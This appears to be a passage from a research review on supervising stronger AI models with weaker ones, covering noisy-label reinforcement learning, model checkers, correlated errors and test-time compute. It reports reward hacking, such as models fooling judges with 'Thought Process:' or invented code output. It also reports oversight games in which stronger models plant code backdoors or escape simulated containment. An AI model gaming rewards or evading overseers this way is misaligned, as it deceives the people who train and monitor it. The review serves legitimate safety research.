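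Definitions of difficulty are probably only part of the explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on models' own losses, and easy data still worked well. However, they compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, while the extreme groups in the later ten-level experiment each contained 10%, so the gap in difficulty was wider there.

The starting models also differed. Llama-2-70B was a base model, and base models can gain a lot from a few examples of how to answer questions. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already been post-trained, which further fine-tuning can easily damage. On MATH, training on the dataset's own correct solutions made every model much worse, so Kordi and colleagues had to use solutions written by similar models instead. Some of the losses across wide gaps may have a similar cause.

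The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, but in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easier planning tasks improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best. This fits the large gains from reinforcement learning on easy tasks in the online shop.

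The right definition of difficulty depends on who is supervising. For a human labeller, it should reflect what people can label reliably. If human and model difficulty are only weakly related, the tasks that people find easy will include many that are hard for the student, which helps a human supervisor. A weaker model has less of this advantage, because models that are far apart in ability tend to agree on which tasks are hard. The tasks that a weak model can label reliably are therefore likely to be easy for the student too. This makes the results of Kordi and colleagues more worrying when the supervisor is a weak model than when it is a person.

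### Misleading features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Benchmark questions are usually tidier than the work a supervisor would need help with. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, examined three ways real data might be worse. They assumed the supervisor had labels for an easy task but none for the hard one. Some of their methods used the easy labels, while others used no labels and searched the model's activations or predictions for a pattern that might correspond to truth.

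The main easy-to-hard method trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1's activations to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to classify quite different material. One of the unsupervised methods searched for a direction in the activations that gave a claim and its negation opposite truth values with high confidence.

The first problem was a misleading feature that was more prominent to the model than the truth. Canavan and colleagues gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, and added a remark that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

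They found a similar problem with statements by politicians. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's verdicts matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes. Easy labels offer little protection here, because a set of number comparisons contains no professors or politicians, so a probe trained on it doesn't learn to ignore them.

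The second problem was unbalanced data, because in many safety applications nearly all the examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could distinguish safe from malicious sequences of computer commands when 50%, 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training examples were safe. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

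When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 with the 70B model, and the imbalance could not affect it because it never used those examples. This advantage of easy labels depended on the model. With the 8B model, the same probe scored only 0.67, while an unsupervised method could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

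Imbalanced training data did not always hurt performance. Two of the unsupervised methods did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when all the GSM8K solutions in the training set were wrong, but both did much worse when all the solutions were correct.

The third problem was questions without a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the solutions and middling scores, indicating uncertainty, to the political claims. They measured how much of the variance in the combined scores came from the mathematics. This share would be close to 100% if the political claims all received middling scores, and 50% if both kinds received the same range of scores. It was below 60% for every method, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, which means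 the methods were about as confident on political values as on arithmetic.

Training a probe on both the easy labels and the unlabelled hard data sometimes helped, as did combining many probes, but neither method was reliable across the three problems. These tests do not cover every form of easy-to-hard generalization. The gap between comparing two numbers and judging computer commands is much wider than the gap between high-school and college physics, and Canavan and colleagues tested only probes and prompts, not fine-tuning. They could detect the failures because they had correct labels for the hard tasks. Without such labels, a supervisor might not notice that the model was agreeing with the professor.

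## Reinforcement learning when the reward is unreliable

A supervisor that cannot write good solutions to hard tasks can still let the student attempt them and reward the answers that look right. The student then trains on its own answers, so every mistaken reward reinforces something it already does.

### Rewards compared within a group

RLVR usually relies on group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model samples a group of answers to one problem, and a verifier gives each a reward, typically 1 or 0. Each answer then gets an advantage:

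advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the large model from the competition example gets 12 of 16 attempts right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. If the small model gets one of 16 right, that answer has an advantage of 3.87 and the others have an advantage of −0.26 each, so training reinforces a rare right answer more strongly than a common one.

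If all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is 0, so a group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. With pass rate p, a group of G answers has a 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G chance of containing both.

| Pass rate | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% |

This is why trainers filter problems by the current model's pass rate, as in the 20% to 80% range that Lambert describes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that some methods also discard uniform groups during training.

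An unreliable verifier makes filtering more important. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On a problem with a pass rate of 1%, 1,000 attempts contain 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 9 of the right answers and 99 of the wrong ones, so about 92% of the rewards go to wrong answers. At a pass rate of 50%, only 10% of the rewards do.

### Training on corrupted labels

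In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles to find out how much error RLVR can withstand. Each model first attempted every candidate problem 16 times, and the researchers kept the problems it solved between 1 and 15 times. This filter is loose because they trained with groups of 8 attempts, and a group that size has only about a 40% chance of containing both correct and incorrect answers when the problem's pass rate is one in 16.

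They then corrupted the labels of a random share of the training problems, which usually numbered 2,048 in total. For each chosen problem, they had the model answer 96 times and used its most common wrong answer as the label.

Most models did about as well with up to 30% of labels corrupted as with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted. Llama models got worse on those subjects when 50% or more of the labels were corrupted, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

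When 70% of the labels are wrong, the model can't be learning much mathematics from them. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training. The Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, while graph puzzles are rare in pre-training data. As with weak labels in supervised training, the rewards seem to bring out abilities that the student already has.

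This experiment used correct labels to select only training problems that the student could sometimes solve. A weak supervisor might not be able to provide this advantage, because without those labels it would have to estimate the pass rate from its own verdicts.

### Reward saturation and faithful reasoning

The Llama models' training rewards on mathematics were almost the same regardless of how many labels were wrong, which suggests that the models memorized wrong answers as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues studied this using reward saturation, the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. Once a model earns the reward on nearly every training problem, the answers within most groups all get the same reward, so the model can learn little from them.

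With eight training problems and correct labels, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Models that saturated sooner were generally less robust to corrupted labels. The number of steps is only a rough guide, though, since the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated after 170 steps and gained 32.1 points.

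The models that saturated quickly still gave varied answers. On mathematics, Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's but less often faithful. An answer is faithful if its reasoning supports its final result. A solution to the competition problem that finds only the 51 points on the first line and then states 117 is correct but unfaithful. Rewarding it does little to teach the model how to solve similar problems.

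Faithfulness alone did not distinguish the models on science, where nearly all their reasoning supported their answers, so Rahman and colleagues had to measure variety among only the faithful answers there. They also used another language model to judge faithfulness, on just eight problems at a time.

A second experiment gives better evidence that preparation before reinforcement learning matters. Rahman and colleagues took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and gave some copies continual pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned every copy on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either explicit reasoning traces, which show the working at length, or only the final solutions. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning under three conditions: with eight training problems, with 70% of the labels corrupted, or with a reward for matching the model's own majority answer.

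The standard Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not improve under any of these conditions. Fine-tuning it on reasoning traces made its reasoning more faithful, delayed saturation, and led to real gains with eight problems and with majority rewards. With corrupted labels, the traces helped substantially only after continual pre-training. Combining continual pre-training with fine-tuning on the traces worked best in all three conditions.

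Reasoning traces probably help because they give the model a way to earn rewards other than memorizing answers. The amount of text may also have contributed, since the traces contained about a billion tokens and the final solutions about 270 million. This approach also required reliable supervision in advance, because Rahman and colleagues kept only traces with correct final answers. A weak supervisor might have to provide such traces on easier problems and hope that careful reasoning carries over to harder ones.

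### How much harm wrong labels do

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the idea that RLVR is robust to bad labels. An earlier study had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned nearly as much from entirely wrong labels as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked those labels and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the automatic checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form of the answer.

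After the researchers removed the correct labels, training on the wrong ones gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct labels. This was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box. The average drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%, and the researchers found no error rate that did no harm.

This conflicts less with Rahman and colleagues' findings than it might seem, because a model can improve despite many wrong labels and still end up worse than it would have been with correct ones. Rahman and colleagues too used an automatic checker to decide which answers were wrong, so some of the labels they counted as corrupted may have been right.

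Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes in a dataset for translating questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. They found errors in 372 of 600 training examples and corrected them by hand. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is some of the best evidence about real supervision, because the errors occurred naturally and some of the models were large.

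The damage from a wrong label depends on whether the model ever gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. If the label for the competition problem were 4,096, every attempt would probably be marked wrong and the model would learn nothing. If the label were 118, a wrong answer the model does give, training would reinforce that mistake. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of the labels were right at the start but 92% of the rewards were, because few wrong answers matched the wrong labels.

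Even inactive labels can lower a model's score when problems are scarce. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, and its average score was 44.5% with 10% inactive labels but 36.1% with 50%. They then replaced a label during training with the model's own most common answer if that answer stayed the same over time and its share kept rising. This raised the score with 50% inactive labels to 44.9%.

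The repair added an average of 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones across all noise levels. It works because learning from correctly labelled problems also improves the model's answers to mislabelled ones early in training. But a mistake the model makes consistently could pass both tests. Zhu and Kang had less success with five existing changes to the training algorithm, including one that they gave the true error rate.

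Results on Qwen models need particular care, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used one. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When given 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the explanation.

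### Random and systematic errors

As in supervised training, random mistakes are the easiest to overcome. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a verifier that makes them and finds that the outcome depends on

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If J is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly. If J is 0, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. The verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8. On the problem with a pass rate of 1%, most rewards go to wrong answers, but a right answer is still nine times as likely as a wrong one to be rewarded, and random mistakes cancel out over enough attempts.

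The code experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) mostly fit this account. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of answers. Reversing them 20% of the time lowered the score by less than 1 point, and 30% lowered it by about 2, though with only 90 test problems the true losses could be larger. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so at 20% the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its usual size, leaving aside some details of the algorithm. Errors in individual answers seemed to do more harm at the same rate, possibly because they distort the comparison within the group.

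Plesner and colleagues sampled new errors each time they gave the model a problem. A weak supervisor's errors are likely to be more consistent, and the student can learn to exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such systematic errors on sums of decimal numbers, where they could always compute the right answer.

Verifiers that systematically rejected right answers mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Systematically accepting wrong answers was more harmful. A verifier that accepted near misses soon accepted almost everything, so the answers in each group mostly got the same reward, and progress stopped at a mediocre level.

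Accepting any answer that contained the word "Certainly" also halted progress early. Accepting any answer that contained "python" left the model with a final pass rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it trained with a correct verifier. Rewarding "Certainly" did less harm because answers with that word usually contained sound arithmetic. To earn the "python" reward, the model wrote code and made up its output.

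The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted by limiting it to one side of the right answer. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Using a correct verifier on every tenth step mostly fixed the cases where progress had stopped, but preventing collapse required one on every second step. Occasional reliable checks may therefore help a weak supervisor, but the number needed depends on the supervisor's errors, which may be undetected.

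A model can learn to exploit such weaknesses during training even when nobody planted them. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to write only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs, because the language model judging it accepted this as a correct answer. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for agreeing with its own majority answer on science questions, it learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. In one case, it did so after its reasoning had correctly reached 68.4 grams.

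### Rewards from real verifiers

Researchers introduced most of these errors deliberately, whereas a weak supervisor's errors come from the limits of its ability. Errors that arise naturally can be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred extra ones. For the main model, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the programs they wrongly accepted had real bugs. Yet the version trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than the version trained with the extra tests. It had not learned to exploit the gaps in the tests within 400 steps, though a more capable model might.

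Plesner and colleagues studied a setup closer to weak supervision. They had a language model predict whether each program would pass the tests, instead of running them. One judge was Qwen3-4B, half the size of the student, and the other was a 30B model. The student's average test score was 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 with real test results. It peaked at 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.704 with the smaller one, which is 93% and 53% of the improvement achieved with real test results.

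With the smaller judge, the student's real score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising, probably because the student was learning to write programs that the judge wrongly accepted. Each result comes from a single run, and part of the improvement may be due to better formatting.

Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the student worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those figures are not general thresholds, since the kind of error matters too. Greater accuracy may also help little once a verifier is good enough. In one case, a model verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the student by only 0.8 points.

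A better verifier also helped on open-ended requests that have no answer key. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded a student for answers that a separate model, the verifier, assigned a high probability. They trained the same student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with each of eight verifiers, and judge models compared its answers from before and after training. The trained student won 55.8% of the time with a verifier whose weights were random, 63.0% with a copy of itself, and 70.0% with the most capable verifier, Gemma-4-E4B. Gains generally rose with the verifier's capability, but not strictly with its size.

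Even a verifier no stronger than the student was therefore somewhat useful. But this reward mainly pushes the student towards answers that the verifier might have written itself, which is more desirable when the verifier is the better model. Gorbett and Shirazi trained only students with up to 1.5 billion parameters, so they did not test what happens when a weak verifier rewards a highly capable student.

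The programming problems that Plesner and colleagues used were also basic, and their 4B judge could probably have solved many of them itself. Its verdicts would probably be less reliable on programs it could not have written.

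## Weaker models as checkers of stronger ones

A weak supervisor would be far more useful if it could judge solutions it could not produce. The main reason to hope it can is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

For example, factoring 8,633 into two whole numbers greater than 1 takes some trial and error, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 works. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the two numbers.

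Checking a long argument may take as much understanding as writing it. Suppose the writer of a forty-page proof applies a theorem about finite sets to an infinite set. Every sentence may read well, and to notice the gap, a reader has to know the theorem's conditions and remember that this set doesn't meet them. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but most work isn't written in one.

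*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found a similar divide. Checking improved results most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and less on questions of fact or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes nearly the same knowledge as giving it. But in experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at checking facts than at producing them, though only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

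### What an accepted answer is worth

A checker can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, so researchers use two measures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%.

Someone relying on the checker mostly wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be right. That also depends on the solver's pass rate p:

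share of accepted answers that are right = TPR × p / (TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p))

If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the solver is right half the time, 90% of the accepted answers are right. If the solver is right only 5% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 50 right and 950 wrong. The checker accepts 45 of the right answers and 95 of the wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted answers are right.

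Sampling more answers doesn't raise this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if we pick at random among the accepted answers to a problem, the chance of picking a right one rises towards the limit as we sample more, but never exceeds it.

Lu and colleagues subtract the solver's pass rate from this share and call the result the verifier gain. It is 40 percentage points in the first case and 27 in the second. The checker is still useful in the second case, because an accepted answer is about six times as likely to be right as an unchecked one. However, about two in three accepted answers are wrong.

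The checker's two rates change when the solver is more capable. If they stayed the same and the solver were right 95% of the time, more than 99% of accepted answers would be right.

### Fifteen models checking one another

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both solvers and checkers. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 problems), general knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901).

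Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the average pass rate across the 15 models measured a problem's difficulty. Each checker then judged eight answers per problem from every solver, half of them correct where possible. The checker had no answer key and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Harder problems lowered the TPR but had no consistent effect on the TNR. This seems to be because checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the checker's own answer is more likely to be wrong, so the checker is more likely to reject a correct answer that differs from its own. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected answers to hard problems, 39.1% of its explanations contained a mistake of this kind.

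Comparing answers can be worse than guessing. On a question with three options, a checker that has settled on a wrong option will always reject the right one. If the solver's wrong answers are evenly split between the two wrong options, the checker will also accept half of them. Its TPR is then 0% and its TNR 50%, which average 25%, while a coin toss would average 50%. Zhou and colleagues call this average "balanced accuracy", and it fell below 50% on hard reasoning problems.

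The solver's ability mainly affected how often checkers rejected wrong answers (the TNR). On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so differences in which problems the solvers failed don't fully explain the gap. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or never gave a final answer. Strong solvers were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which left fewer signs of error. Checkers that reason at length also rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger solvers.

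Some of the decline may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, a solver's correct answer can be marked as an error, and a checker that accepts it appears to have missed one. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong solver's apparent errors, because it makes fewer real ones. But they probably can't account for most of the fall from 68% to 17%.

A fall of this size removes most of the benefit of checking. For example, if the checker accepts 90% of each solver's correct answers (a TPR of 90%), checking would raise a weaker solver's accuracy from 50% to 74% but a stronger one's only from 80% to 81%.

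Iyengar found a similar pattern with programming tests, which don't depend on a model's judgment. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. (A larger set of tests identified the wrong programs.)

Part of the problem may be easier to fix when the checker gives a score. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After he adjusted the passing score for each solver so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 did. The adjustment requires some answers that are known to be right, and it doesn't work for tests that a program either passes or fails.

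### The checker's own ability

Models that were better at solving problems were usually better at checking answers to them. Zhou and colleagues found that the strength of this relationship depended on difficulty, as these examples from mathematics show:

- On hard problems, with average pass rates of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%, so the extra ability made little difference.
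- On medium problems, with average pass rates of 40% to 50%, balanced accuracy rose steadily with ability. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these and reached 75%, while a model that solved about half reached 70%.
- On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. Knowing the right answer was evidently not enough to recognize every flawed solution.

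A supervisor's pass rate is therefore an incomplete test of whether it can check answers. The pass rate is most informative on problems of medium difficulty, and it can't distinguish between checkers that solve every problem.

In one comparison, using GPT-4o to filter answers reduced the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5, closing 75.7% of it. Filtering helped the smaller model more because its mistakes were easier to spot. But this result comes from 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Across whole subject areas, checking mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver. GPT-4o was also a strong checker for both models, so the result provides little evidence about weak supervision.

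Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with a much weaker checker, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o added little over the weaker checker when problems were very easy or very hard, or when the solver was strong. In these cases neither checker helped much, with gains of about 10 points at most, so the weak checker could replace the strong one mainly where checking had little benefit.

### Oversight across a capability gap

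The difficulty persists with newer models. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model answers a question, a second challenges the answer, and the procedure uses their exchange to select the answers that seem most reliable. The hardest test was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the selected answers were 7.1 points less accurate than the rest. Haiku could object only on questions it partly understood, and it accepted answers it couldn't evaluate at all. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5, the selected answers were 27.9 points more accurate than the rest. The size of the capability gap may not be the only reason the two results differ, since Haiku and Sonnet come from the same developer while Gemini and GPT do not.

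Checkers are easier to compare when the solver is the same. On GPQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's selected answers were 97.3% accurate whether the checker was the small Flash-Lite model or GPT-5.5-pro. But the answers not selected were 90.7% accurate with Flash-Lite and 80.0% with GPT-5.5-pro, so the weaker checker's selections were less useful for identifying wrong answers.

The solvers in these experiments were trying to answer correctly. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the stronger model is trying to defeat its overseer. They had models play four games against each other and gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess:

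P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

This is the Rasch formula in different units. An opponent rated 400 points above the overseer should win ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues related these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off when there is nothing left to improve.

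The table gives their estimates of the overseer's success when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw that the opponent has put in a program | 10.0% |
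| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guesses would be right half the time, which helps explain why debate looks much better than the others. The estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Shorter steps are easier, but all of them must succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each succeed together only 64% of the time.

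Whether general ability helped the overseer or the opponent more depended on the task. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the opponent more because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked, not because their working flaws were harder to detect. Oversight might therefore improve if developers can choose tasks in which extra ability mostly helps the overseer.

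The percentages are rough because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the nested results from fitted lines. The opponents were models prompted to play a role, and the games are much simpler than real work. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that a weak overseer will usually succeed against a much stronger model that is working against it.

### Why shared errors weaken supervision

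A checker's usefulness also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the solver. Suppose a solver is right on 800 of 1,000 questions with four options each, and a checker is right on 700. The checker accepts the solver's answer when both chose the same option. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker accepts 560 right answers and about 20 wrong ones, so about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong.

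Now suppose the checker is wrong on 180 of the 200 questions that the solver gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option as the solver on 60% of those 180. It is still right on 700 questions overall, but it now accepts 108 wrong answers, more than five times as many as before, along with 680 right ones. About 14% of the accepted answers are therefore wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

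*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which found the same trend among 130 models, uses a similarity measure that adjusts for the models' accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, halfway between 82% and complete agreement, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

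Judges in that study gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Across nine judges, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Part of this arose because the more similar models were often more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also links failures that a judge shares with another model to the judge approving that model's answers too often.

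Kim and colleagues graded models against each judge's own answers and found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. When the stronger model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the correct answer wrong. Rewards from such a judge would train the stronger model to repeat the judge's mistakes.

Shared errors also reduce what a student can learn from a supervisor's labels. *Great Models Think Alike* tested weak-to-strong training on 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, and found that students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). Some of the gain came from questions that the supervisor got right but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42.2% of these questions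 correctly. There are fewer such questions when the two models share more errors.

### More checkers and different checkers

If one checker shares the solver's blind spots, we might hope that several checkers together would not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The effective number of independent votes is

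n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Many of these questions are ambiguous, so some answers counted as errors are reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But Kohli found the equivalent of about two independent votes on preference pairs as well.

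Other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found error correlations of about 0.65 on rough numerical estimates. Faulty answer keys, which can make errors look shared, were not the main cause, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error very little.

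However, two capable models may not always fail on the same questions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, though the test had just 62 questions.

It therefore makes sense to choose a checker that differs from the solver. Lu and colleagues found that models gained most from a checker from another family, less from one in their own, and least from checking themselves. Checkers were more likely to accept wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own. Stronger models were better at checking models from other families but no better at improving their own answers, perhaps because many of them already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of answers, compared with 1% to 2% for older Llama and Qwen models.

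A developer who wants an older, trusted model to supervise a new one probably knows its own older model best. But that model is also likely to come from the same family as the new one and to share more of its mistakes than an unrelated model would.

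## How test-time compute works and where difficulty limits it

Checking is also useful outside supervision. A model can attempt the same question many times, and a checker can choose which answer to keep. This is one of several ways to use extra computation to get better answers, and how well each works depends on how hard the question is for the model.

### Ways to spend computation on an answer

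A model can reason for longer before it answers. Developers can train it to do this or force it to by blocking the token that would end the answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method follows a single line of thought, so a model that misreads the question early can recover only by correcting itself.

A model can also make several independent attempts. The final answer can then be the most common one (majority vote) or the one from the attempt that a verifier scores highest (best-of-N). Snell and colleagues combined the two by adding up the scores of all attempts with the same final answer and picking the answer with the highest total. Suppose three attempts at the competition problem reach 117, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and one reaches 118, with a score of 0.9. Plain best-of-N picks 118, but the combined method picks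 117, whose scores add up to 1.5. Independent attempts can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the longest one.

In sequential revision, a model writes each new attempt with its earlier ones in its context. Prompting alone did little to make the models of 2024 correct their own mistakes, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned one to do so. Each training example contained up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Snell and colleagues preferred wrong answers that resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to repair an attempt instead of starting again. The model's accuracy kept rising beyond four revisions. But its training examples had never included a correct answer to leave unchanged, and it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Snell and colleagues therefore used a vote or a verifier to choose among all the revisions, instead of keeping the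 last.

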